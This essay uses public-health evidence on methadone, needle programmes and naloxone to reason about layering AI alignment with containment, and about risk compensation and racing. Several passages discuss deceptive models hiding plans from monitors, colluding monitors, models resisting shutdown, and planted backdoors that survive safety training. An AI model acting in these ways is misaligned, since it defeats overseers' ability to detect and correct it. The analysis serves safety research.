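Surveys of nearly 8,000 people who inject drugs in Scotland suggest that methadone and clean needles act on separate factors. Palmateer, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid Decline in HCV Incidence among People Who Inject Drugs*, found that people on methadone had nearly 80% lower odds of injecting every day. People with plenty of clean needles had about 55% lower odds of having shared a needle, and sharing was associated with roughly seven times the odds of a recent hepatitis C infection.

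Platt, Minozzi and colleagues (2017) reviewed 28 studies for Cochrane in *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission*. The treatment was mostly methadone, though some patients took a similar drug, buprenorphine. "High" needle coverage usually meant a clean needle for every injection or regular visits to an exchange.

| Service | Relative risk of hepatitis C | 95% confidence interval |
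|---|---|---|
| Methadone, any dose | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.63 |
| Methadone, 60 mg a day or more | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.94 |
| Methadone, under 60 mg a day | 0.85 | 0.44 to 1.65 |
| High needle coverage | 0.79 | 0.39 to 1.61 |
| Low needle coverage | 1.43 | 0.82 to 2.49 |
| Methadone with high needle coverage | 0.26 | 0.07 to 0.89 |
| Methadone with low needle coverage | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.68 |

Multiplying the separate effects of methadone and high needle coverage gives 0.50 × 0.79 ≈ 0.40. The estimate for the two together is 0.26, a 74% reduction, which is larger than multiplication predicts. But that estimate comes from only three studies, and its interval includes both 0.40 and 0.50, the result expected if high needle coverage added nothing to methadone. The predicted 0.40 is also uncertain, with an interval from about 0.19 to 0.83 if the errors in the two separate estimates are unrelated. The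 evidence favours offering both services over offering neither, but it can't establish whether their effects multiply.

The prediction also depends on where the needle studies took place. In two European studies, the relative risk for high coverage was 0.24 (interval 0.09 to 0.62), which is also the figure in WHO's guide. Multiplying it by methadone's 0.50 gives 0.12. In three North American studies, the relative risk was 1.25, so the product is 0.63. Even the European figure is unsettled, because the journal version of the review, *Needle and syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing HCV transmission*, reports it as 0.44.

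Platt and colleagues suspect that North American needle exchanges look ineffective partly because of who attends them. In Vancouver, people who visited an exchange every day caught HIV more often than others, but researchers later attributed this to cocaine injection, sex work and homelessness. Stimulant use is also more common among North American injectors, and methadone substitutes only for opioids.

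None of the 28 studies was a randomised trial, and Platt and colleagues judged 24 of the 26 they could assess to be at serious or critical risk of bias. Someone who signs up for methadone may already be trying to take fewer risks, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is. Bias could also make needle exchanges look less effective than they are, as in Amsterdam.

British data fit multiplication more closely. Turner, Hutchinson and colleagues pooled several British studies in *The impact of needle and syringe provision and opiate substitution therapy* (2011). Each service roughly halved the risk of infection, and the two together reduced it by up to 80%, compared with the 75% expected if their effects multiply. In the Scottish surveys, people with both services had 0.29 times the odds of a recent infection (interval 0.11 to 0.74). When Palmateer and colleagues gave more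 weight to people who injected more often, the estimate from the same data fell to 0.05. Because the estimate changed almost sixfold with the method of analysis, it is too unstable to confirm that the effects multiply exactly.

Studies of combined services mostly describe patients who kept injecting while on methadone, because those who stopped no longer needed needles. That probably explains why methadone with low needle coverage looks worse in the table than methadone overall. The same problem applies to any second layer, because it matters only where the first has failed, and those cases may be unusually hard to protect.

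### Full and partial participation

The Amsterdam cohort suggests that partial participation in harm reduction may achieve very little. Van Den Berg, Smit and colleagues (2007), in *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, followed 714 people who had injected drugs, tracking some of them for up to 20 years. Full participation meant taking at least 60 mg of methadone a day and either getting every needle from the exchange or not injecting at all. Partial participants were still injecting and used only one of the two services, or used both incompletely.

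| Participation | New hepatitis C infections per 100 people per year | Relative risk of hepatitis C | Relative risk of HIV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial | 24.1 | 1.17 (0.59 to 2.31) | 0.87 (0.50 to 1.52) |
| Full | 3.5 | 0.36 (0.13 to 1.03) | 0.43 (0.21 to 0.87) |

The relative risks account for differences such as how long people had been injecting. Partial participants were not much safer than people who used neither service, though they should have been if each service halved the risk on its own. Van Den Berg and colleagues concluded that cities need to offer both.

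The definition of full participation makes this conclusion less certain. It includes people on methadone who had stopped injecting, and they were safer mainly because they no longer used needles. People who had stopped injecting and took no methadone had only 1.6 new hepatitis C infections per 100 people per year. Some of the apparent benefit of combining the services therefore comes from successful prevention. The hepatitis C result also depends on just six infections among full participants.

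Low doses are another possible explanation. Van Santen and colleagues report that the city's health service first gave low doses because many drug users feared becoming addicted to methadone. The average dose in the cohort rose from 41 mg a day in 1985 to 59 mg in 1994, after the Netherlands had changed its policy in response to research from New York. For years, many people in the programme received less than is now considered adequate.

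*Comprehensive needle and syringe program and opioid agonist therapy reduce HIV* (2023) applies a stricter method to cohorts from Amsterdam, Vancouver and Melbourne. The researchers described the randomised trial they would have liked to run, then analysed existing records as if it had taken place, adjusting for differences between people who used the services and people who didn't. Full participation cut the risk of hepatitis C by 76% (relative risk 0.24, interval 0.11 to 0.51) and of HIV by 41% (0.59, interval 0.36 to 0.96). The stricter method makes it more likely that the services caused the benefit. But the result can't show how much a second service adds to the first, because the comparison group combined partial participants with people who used neither service, and full participation again included people who had stopped injecting.

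If protections do need a minimum dose, dividing a small budget between them could be a mistake. The earlier worked example assumed that the first money spent on each layer does the most good, but methadone may not work that way. Suppose a clinic can give every patient 30 mg or half of them 60 mg. If the Cochrane review's dose estimates are right, the low dose for everyone leaves 85% of the risk, while the higher dose for half leaves (1 + 0.52) / 2 = 76%. These estimates are too uncertain to guide a clinic, but funders of AI safety face the same issue, because a monitoring team too small to read its alerts may add almost no protection.

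Data from Kenya show that services can also affect each other. *Impact of scaling up harm reduction interventions on injecting risk behaviours* (Walker, Akiyama and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of 4,897 people, carried out while the country was introducing methadone-type treatment and needle programmes. People who were only on treatment injected 0.21 times as often as people using neither service, and people who only used a needle programme injected 1.13 times as often. Multiplying these figures gives 0.24 for people using both, but the actual figure was 0.56. The most likely reason is again that people on treatment who still collect needles are the ones still injecting.

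Methadone-type treatment also seemed to help people with HIV keep the virus under control, which makes them less likely to pass it on. Those on treatment had about three times the odds of viral control. Walker and colleagues found no such benefit from needle provision. They could not test whether the two services multiplied protection against HIV infection, because they had only eight person-years of follow-up for people on treatment, with no infections.

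### A package of measures in 67 communities

The best randomised test of a layered programme, the HEALing Communities Study, was less encouraging. It covered 67 communities with 8.2 million adults in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio. Researchers randomly assigned 34 communities to begin a package of overdose measures in January 2020 and 33 to wait until July 2022. *Reach of Community-Selected Strategies to Reduce Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths* (Hall, Glasgow and colleagues, 2025) describes how local coalitions chose measures to suit their area. They could distribute naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, or expand treatment with drugs such as methadone. Publicity campaigns encouraged people to use these services, and the package also promoted safer prescribing.

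In the main result, communities with the package had 9% fewer opioid overdose deaths than those still waiting. Freisthler, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths*, looked at overdoses of all drugs and found an 8% lower death rate (relative risk 0.92, interval 0.78 to 1.07), so the package might have prevented anywhere from none of these deaths to about a fifth.

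Their estimate that the package prevented 525 deaths is probably too high. It uses the raw death rates, which were 17% lower in communities with the package, without adjusting for differences that existed beforehand. The adjusted difference of 8% would imply about 225 deaths prevented. They also found 37% fewer deaths involving an opioid and a stimulant other than cocaine. That result could be luck, since it was one of several comparisons, and they found little difference in deaths that combined opioids with cocaine or with benzodiazepines (sedatives).

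Freisthler and colleagues offer several reasons for the small overall effect. Overdose deaths rose everywhere during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, spread into stimulants and counterfeit pills, so people could die from an opioid they never meant to take. Health departments were busy with the pandemic, and only 38% of the chosen measures were running before researchers began counting deaths. Communities in the control group may also have introduced similar measures with other government money.

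These explanations are plausible, but the package might still have failed in better conditions. They also show that measures that look separate can depend on the same people. Naloxone and methadone work in different ways, but the pandemic delayed both by overwhelming the departments that had to provide them.

Methadone was also hard to expand quickly. Hall and colleagues note that only about 2,000 American treatment programmes can dispense it for addiction, and that a new one may need a year or more to get accredited. In 2022 only about a quarter of adults with opioid addiction received any medication for it. A package that halves the risk of death for the people it reaches, but reaches only one in five, reduces deaths by 10%.

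Who receives each measure also affects whether protection multiplies across a population. Suppose two measures each halve the risk, and each reaches half the people. If both reach the same half, those people have a quarter of their original risk, everyone else has all of it, and the average risk is 62.5% of the original. If the measures reach different halves, everyone has half their original risk, so the average is 50%.

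AI safety could have the same problem. If careful developers both align and contain their models while careless ones do neither, most of the danger will come from models with no protection. Email filters, screening of DNA orders and other defences that don't depend on the developer also protect against careless developers' models, so they may add more protection than another safeguard at a careful developer.

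### When the holes line up

Engineers often describe layered protection with the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up. A shared failure is a hole in the same place in several slices.

Suppose alignment and containment each fail 10% of the time. Their correlation, ρ, measures how far they tend to fail together, from 0 if the failures are independent to 1 if they always coincide. When both have the same failure rate p, the chance that both fail is

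p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation | Chance that both fail | Chance that the second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If two layers each work 90% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures nearly doubles the chance that both fail, compared with independent failures. At a correlation of 0.5, the second layer removes less than half of the risk that remains after the first.

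Correlation can arise from a single shared cause. Suppose that 5% of the time a company is in such a hurry to release a model that both protections fail. The rest of the time, each fails independently about 5.3% of the time, so each still has an overall failure rate of 10%. The chance that both fail is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 5.3%

A third protection with the same weakness lowers this only to about 5.0%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. Making the company rush half as often would reduce it to about 2.8%. Once a shared cause accounts for most of the risk, working on that cause is better than adding layers that it also defeats.

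### Seven ways to align a model

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examine how far alignment techniques share weaknesses. They compare seven techniques:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following rules that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
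- Debate: two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, and change it directly.
- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, trains a stronger system on the results, and repeats the process.

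For each technique, they asked whether seven general conditions could make it fail:

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The model applies its training in dangerous ways in new situations | 6 | 0 |
| The model becomes deceptive early in training | 4 | 0 |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | 4 | 1 |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes the model misbehave broadly | 4 | 0 |
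| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers cannot or will not pay the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

These counts come from their summary table. They add in the text that deception and collusion could also defeat iterated amplification, which would raise the count for each by one.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. All three depend on somebody being able to judge a model's work, and they adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities. A company that used all three would therefore have less protection than it would get from three methods with different weaknesses.

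In an experiment that Dung and Mai cite, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted a hidden "backdoor" in models, which made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in their instructions. Three standard methods, including human feedback and training on deliberately difficult cases, did not remove the backdoor even in combination. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment does not show how often such behaviour would arise naturally.

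The main consequence for research is that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if its failures are independent of the existing technique's. Suppose a company already has one technique that fails 10% of the time. Adding another that also fails 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, leaves a 5.5% chance that both fail. Adding an independent technique that fails 20% of the time leaves a 2% chance. Even an independent technique that failed half the time would be slightly better than the correlated one, leaving a 5% chance.

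Dung and Mai therefore want more research on combining debate with representation engineering. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering would miss, while representation engineering doesn't need a human judge who can follow an argument. In their table, only dangerous behaviour in new situations clearly defeats both. Since that condition could defeat every technique except Scientist AI, they also call for more work on how models apply their training to new situations.

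Scientist AI has the fewest weaknesses in theory, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai doubt that competing private companies would accept that disadvantage, so they suggest that governments fund Scientist AI. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve, so that developers have another way to train models if, for instance, they begin to resist being shut down.

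Dung and Mai compared the techniques by reasoning about them, not by measuring failure rates. They count a technique as vulnerable if a condition gives it a "non-negligible" chance of failing, so two techniques with the same entry in the table might still fail at different times. The table also does not show how likely each condition is, so a technique with one common weakness could be worse than one with five rare ones. Some techniques may not combine, since debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and values together, while most companies teach the abilities first. Dung and Mai present their conclusions as tentative, and the general warning about shared weaknesses is much better supported than any ranking of techniques.

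### What alignment and containment might share

Dung and Mai compared alignment techniques only with one another. They left out monitoring and other measures that limit harm from an imperfectly aligned model, though they thought these were promising additions because they work so differently from alignment techniques. It is therefore still an open question whether alignment and containment fail together, but the same conditions can be applied to both.

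Commercial pressure is probably the most important shared cause of failure in prevention and harm reduction. A company racing a competitor has reasons to shorten alignment training, skip tests, and give its model wider access before the monitoring is ready. As in the HEALing study, the measures may work in different ways but depend on one overstretched organisation. Outside auditors or legal requirements could make the two protections less likely to fail together, even without technical improvements to either.

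Reliance on similar models is another likely source of shared failure. Monitoring a model with a copy of itself, or with another model from the same company, is cheap. But if both learned from the same data, the monitor may overlook the same dangers or have the same hidden flaw. Two such models might also collude more easily. A monitor from a different developer should help, though less than it seems to if companies train on much the same text using the same methods. Simpler software that blocks certain actions would have different weaknesses, but it would miss anything its programmers hadn't anticipated.

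Deception could defeat alignment training and some kinds of monitoring at once. A model that behaves well to avoid retraining may also hide its plans from a monitor. But some containment doesn't depend on detecting the model's intentions. A deceptive model can't delete a backup it has no way to reach. Adding access limits and offline backups to alignment training is therefore closer to combining methadone with clean needles, because the added measures act on a different step.

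A sudden jump in ability is harder to guard against because it might weaken almost every form of containment at once. Human feedback becomes less useful once people can't judge a model's work, and a monitor has the same difficulty judging its actions. A much more capable model might also get past access limits that had contained its predecessors, while hospitals and power companies would have less time to prepare. People who put alignment first worry most about this scenario. If progress is gradual, failures of the different safeguards should be less correlated.

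A funder who wants safeguards that fail independently should therefore choose containment measures selectively. An AI monitor built from the model it watches shares more weaknesses with alignment than a restricted password does, and a public agency's backup plan is less exposed to a company's deadlines than either. These are judgments about likely causes of failure, and reliably estimating how correlated the failures are would require tests.

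Developers could start by testing containment on models that alignment has failed to fix. Suppose they had 20 such models, each of which attempted something harmful, and a monitor that normally misses 10% of harmful acts. If the monitor's failures were independent of alignment failures, it should miss about 2 of the 20. With a correlation of 0.5, it should miss about 11. Even a small test could detect a difference that large. Researchers can create test models by planting backdoors, as Hubinger and colleagues did, but a model that became deceptive on its own might be harder to catch. The test could therefore show that a monitor is a poor second layer, but it could not rule out failure against a naturally misaligned model.

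## Whether limiting damage encourages more risk

Protections that fail independently can still achieve less than expected if people respond by taking more risk. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, and a developer with better monitoring may release a stronger model. The classic example in Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though stock-car racing seems to be an exception.

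### How much extra risk cancels a protection

The total harm from a risky activity is the number of risky acts multiplied by the average harm per act. Suppose a measure cuts the harm per act by 40%. Each act then does 0.6 times as much harm as before, so people would have to commit 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many acts, a rise of two thirds, to cancel the gain. In general, a measure that cuts harm per act by a share r breaks even when acts rise by

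r / (1 − r)

| Cut in harm per act | Rise in risky acts that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

A small change in behaviour can therefore cancel a weak protection, but hardly any plausible change could cancel a very strong one. A change too small to cancel the protection completely still leaves a benefit. For example, if harm per act falls by 40% and the number of acts rises by 20%, total harm is 0.6 × 1.2 = 72% of what it was.

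In Walker and colleagues' Kenyan survey, people who used only a needle programme injected 1.13 times as often as people who used no service. Even if the programme caused all of that difference, the extra injections would cancel the benefit only if clean needles cut the risk of each injection by less than about 12%.

### Naloxone and drug use

Naloxone is a good test because it makes an overdose less deadly and does nothing to discourage drug use. The economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee made the best-known case against wider access in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018). Doleac and Mukherjee compared changes in American states that had passed laws expanding access to naloxone with changes in states that had not yet done so. After the laws passed, opioid-related emergency visits and thefts rose. Opioid deaths did not fall overall, and in the Midwest they rose by 14%.

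Doleac and Mukherjee suggested two reasons why naloxone might increase opioid misuse. Users might take more risks because an overdose was less likely to kill them, and people saved by naloxone would survive to use drugs again. Only the first is risk compensation, because the second would increase drug use even if nobody took more risks.

The evidence that naloxone encourages riskier drug use is also uncertain. People revived with naloxone may go to hospital when they would otherwise have died at home, so emergency visits could rise without any increase in overdoses. Fentanyl was also spreading at the time, and it reached some regions before others. Miller, Waterhouse-Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths*, object that the moral hazard research does not explain under what circumstances naloxone would increase deaths.

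Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that people can get naloxone. From December 2014, Massachusetts pharmacies could obtain a standing order to supply it without a prescription for each customer. Xuan, Walley and colleagues (2024), in *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time*, found no record of pharmacies using a standing order in 137 of the state's 351 municipalities by the end of 2018. A study that dates access from when a law passed would count all 137 as having access.

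In *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023) analysed interviews with 189 people in Melbourne who injected drugs and had learned how to respond to an overdose, usually taking naloxone home. Participants reported an average of 10.0 injections a week at interviews before the training and 12.9 at the first interview after it. The increase could reflect risk compensation, but the earlier figure pools several interviews per person over many years, during which people's lives changed in other ways.

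The apparent increase disappeared when the researchers compared each person with their own earlier record and adjusted for factors such as housing, income and drug treatment. People injected 0.91 times as often after the training (interval 0.69 to 1.20). They used drugs alone about as often as before, at 1.04 times the earlier rate (interval 0.86 to 1.26). Using alone matters because someone who has passed out needs another person to give them naloxone.

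The study had no untrained comparison group and relied on self-reports, so it can't rule out a modest increase. At the top of the interval, people would be injecting 20% more often, which would cancel the benefit only if having naloxone reduced the risk of death per injection by less than about 17%.

Deaths are a better test than injections, because they reflect both the protection and any extra risk people take. Xuan and colleagues compared opioid deaths in Massachusetts municipalities before and after local pharmacies began dispensing under a standing order. At first the death rate was 1.09 times what the earlier trend predicted (interval 0.99 to 1.20), a difference that could be due to chance. It then fell by 16% a year relative to that trend (interval 9% to 22%). If both estimates are right, the death rate dropped below the earlier trend within about six months.

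Places that dispensed naloxone were larger and began with more than three times the death rate of the others, so something else about them may explain part of the decline. Xuan and colleagues also cite an Ontario study that found no fall in deaths linked to a similar pharmacy programme. The evidence on how many lives these programmes save is therefore mixed, but it gives little support to the claim that they increase deaths overall. Teaching about condoms does not seem to have encouraged sex either, since none of the 39 abstinence-plus trials in Underhill and colleagues' review found a harmful effect.

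Drug users also have reason not to rely on naloxone, because it can cause withdrawal. Colledge-Frisby and colleagues report that people who inject drugs are usually reluctant to use it because of this. A company that restores deleted files from a backup suffers no comparable side effect.

### How a company might respond to safety work

In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) propose pairing an AI agent's permission to take an action with a way to undo it. They give the example of an agent that pays a deposit on a flat before the rest of the application fails. They worry that if undoing actions became too easy and reliable, developers would put less effort into checking beforehand that an agent's actions were what its user wanted. They offer this as a hypothesis, without data.

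Trammell uses a simple model to show how far this kind of response could go. People outside an AI company do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses how capable to make its system, C. Zero stands for the most capable system that carries no risk, and each further unit of C is worth one unit of benefit to the company. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

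P = e^(−C/S)

More capability lowers this chance, and more safety work raises it if capability stays the same. The company values a catastrophe at 0 and a world without risky AI at k, so it chooses C to maximise

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

Adding a little capability increases what the company gains from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), and reduces the chance of survival at a rate of 1/S. The company does best where the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it does best by building nothing risky. Putting this choice back into the first formula gives

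P = e^(k/S − 1)

If k is 0, the company regards a world without risky AI as no better than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is then about 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the company uses all the added safety to build a more capable system. If k is above 0, which is the more probable case, safety work makes a catastrophe more likely once S exceeds k. Safety work helps only if k is negative, meaning the company prefers a catastrophe to a world without risky AI.

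These results depend on the assumption that the company can always gain by making its system more capable. Trammell considers that unrealistic, since more capability eventually costs more than it is worth. The table shows the results for k = 1, with and without an upper limit of 3 on C.

| Safety work (S) | Capability with no limit | Chance of survival | Capability with a limit of 3 | Chance of survival |
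|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With a limit, safety work at first makes a catastrophe more likely, because it makes risky systems worth building. Further safety work then makes a catastrophe less likely. Trammell thinks air travel followed the same path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so few people would die in crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain by flying recklessly.

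The model shows that risk compensation can cancel the whole benefit of a safeguard, or even leave overall risk higher, when a company is rational and has no competitors. Trammell does not claim to know whether the effect is large in AI. That depends on how much safety concerns currently hold companies back. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to pause internal use of a new model suggests that these concerns sometimes do. But companies also run short of chips, electricity and money, and to the extent that these shortages set the pace, better safeguards won't make companies move faster.

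### When competition eats the gain

Competition makes the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation, which has built an online tool for exploring AI competition, describes a model by Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and colleagues in which each company, with a given set of methods, can build a more capable system only by accepting a higher chance of disaster.

Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many models and tell every company about it. Each company could keep its performance the same and gain the extra safety, or give up some or all of that safety to get ahead of its rivals. If they all give up safety, none gains a lead and the risk may return to its original level.

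Whether better safety methods reduce risk depends on how close companies already are to the highest performance they can reach at a reasonable cost. Companies at that limit have no reason to trade extra safety for performance, so a better method always reduces risk. Companies well short of it can use the better method to increase performance instead. A small improvement in methods may then not make them any safer, and total safety rises only when methods become good enough for companies to reach the limit.

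Oddly, safety research helps most when companies are reckless, because they are already going as fast as they can. Companies that hold back out of caution might go further in response to a small safety improvement. In some versions of the model, a discovery even increases total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions.

In the model, competition is less likely to cancel the benefits of some discoveries. A safeguard that works only on less capable systems can reduce risk because a company that moves to a stronger system loses the protection. Giving a safety improvement only to the leading company can also reduce risk, as can helping a company that is behind if the leader is already at its performance limit.

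A newer model of two competing companies, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), supports the general worry. In the model, the companies can keep racing forever if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. Safeguards that lower the risk could therefore remove a reason to slow down. The companies also have more trouble holding back together when they can hide what their systems can do.

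### A race with real players

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more that round whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

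A winner who had cut corners could still lose everything. The chance of this setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covered 338 people:

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Approximate risk of a setback for a winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
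| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

The last column is the maximum risk multiplied by the average share of unsafe choices. It is approximate because winners tended to choose unsafe development more often than losers did.

Players in the 10% group made about 13% more unsafe choices than those in the 90% group, which fits risk compensation. This increase offset only a small part of the benefit of the lower risk, since unsafe choices would have had to become nine times as common to cancel it.

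Even that small effect is uncertain. The researchers originally planned to compare only the 60% and 90% groups, which behaved almost identically. They added the 10% group later, and 67 of its 97 players were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group. After they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

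Opponents seemed to influence players' choices more than the level of risk did. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that falling behind makes people take more risks, but their evidence for this is weaker. When both sides had just played safe, players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. But among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to repeat it. The researchers had not planned either analysis in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm the results.

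The game was also short and had small stakes. Players bore the risks they took, so they had more reason to be careful than a company whose failures mostly hurt other people. Yet more than half of their choices were unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%.

### Chalk for a climber who will fall

Safety measures might do harm even if nobody becomes more reckless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so she might die when she would otherwise have broken a few bones. They argue that making AI safer may have the same effect, and their argument rests on three factual premises:

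- AI will eventually fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures increase how powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails.

If all three are true, safety measures make the expected outcome worse, and people should not provide them.

An invented example shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure this year would do 1 unit of harm, and the harm from a failure grows by 50% each year as AI becomes more powerful. Suppose also that the first failure ends the danger. The table gives the expected harm for different yearly chances of failure, depending on whether the dangerous period eventually ends without a failure. It might end that way because researchers find a reliable way to align AI or governments stop the development of stronger systems.

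| Yearly chance of failure | Danger never ends | Danger ends after five years | Danger ends after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10% | Grows without limit | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If the danger never ends, failure is certain and safety measures only make it worse. In that case, cutting the yearly chance of failure from 50% to 40% doubles the expected harm. If the danger ends after five years, the same cut slightly increases the expected harm, but a cut to 10% reduces it by about a third. If the danger ends after three years, both cuts reduce the expected harm. The argument is therefore a serious objection to weak safety measures during a long dangerous period, but a poor one to strong measures that only have to work for a few years.

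Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become good enough for the argument not to apply. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, such as regulators, programmers and switches that cut the power. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, like hitting the centre of a dartboard every time, while a powerful system could do enormous damage almost at random. Even if AI helps defenders as much as it helps attackers, a brief lead for the attackers could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect safety measures never to be perfect, but they don't show that failure is certain within any particular period.

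The argument also assumes that an early failure would prevent a later, larger one. If AI development simply resumes after the failure, allowing it to happen only adds to the harm. Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this point. They imagine a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first successful attack will then be much larger. They doubt that AI is as predictable as the terrorist, because a small disaster might lead people to prevent the next one. But relying on this would mean accepting at least 10,000 deaths in the hope that governments responded well.

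In the online discussion *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, one commenter objected that the main safety proposal is to pause or halt AI development, which is more like asking the climber to come down than handing out chalk. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some AI research as a policy that might follow from their argument, so the argument may support MIRI's position better than it supports doing nothing.

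### Alignment has the same problem

People usually raise risk compensation as an objection to harm reduction and, by analogy, to containment. In AI, it applies at least as much to alignment. In Modeling Cooperation's example, competition cancels the benefit of discovering a new alignment method, and the safety work in Trammell's model could be either alignment or containment. Trammell suggests that training on human feedback made models more reliable, and that this may already have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

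Alignment may even be more prone to this problem than containment. Its supporters hope good methods will spread because they make models more useful, but companies also want to release more useful models sooner and give them more access. In the climbing example, alignment is like chalk, while containment can be more like a safety net, which reduces the harm from a fall without helping anyone climb.

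Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary safety nets, such as antiviral drugs, as long as these don't speed up the development of stronger AI. But they expect efforts to limit damage to face the same obstacles as efforts to prevent it, and some losses, such as deaths, are irreversible. They also warn that efforts to limit damage may delay failures until systems are more powerful.

How much extra risk a measure encourages probably depends on who controls it. A monitoring system inside an AI developer gives its managers a direct reason to approve a release. A hospital's backup generator protects patients from a cyberattack but is unlikely to affect when a developer releases a model. Resilience paid for by governments or charities may therefore encourage less risk than a developer's own alignment or monitoring work.

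Risk compensation is generally not a good reason to move money from containment to alignment. If companies respond to either by taking 20% more risk, the remaining harm rises by 20% in both cases, so the measure that left less harm before still leaves less.

### Who pays when something goes wrong

The health evidence is reassuring partly because drug users bear most of the risk themselves. Someone with naloxone in the house still has good reason to avoid an overdose. An AI developer keeps the profits from a successful release, while much of the damage from a failed one falls on people who had no part in the decision. A safeguard might therefore increase a developer's risk-taking much more than naloxone increases a drug user's, and the naloxone studies can't rule this out.

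Moral hazard is when people take more risk because someone else will bear the losses. A developer can be subject to both moral hazard and risk compensation. It may take more risk because better monitoring makes a disaster less likely, and because the rest of the world would bear most of the harm if one still happened.

Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, addresses this directly. In Trammell's model, it increases k by making a catastrophe worse for the company compared with building nothing risky. If S is 4 and capability has no upper limit, the chance of survival rises from 37% when k is 0 to 47% when k is 1, 61% when k is 2 and 78% when k is 3. When k is 4, the company builds nothing risky.

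A company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets takes a 1% risk of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company expects to pay only $500 million, a tenth of it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". If it caused human extinction, it would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to sue.

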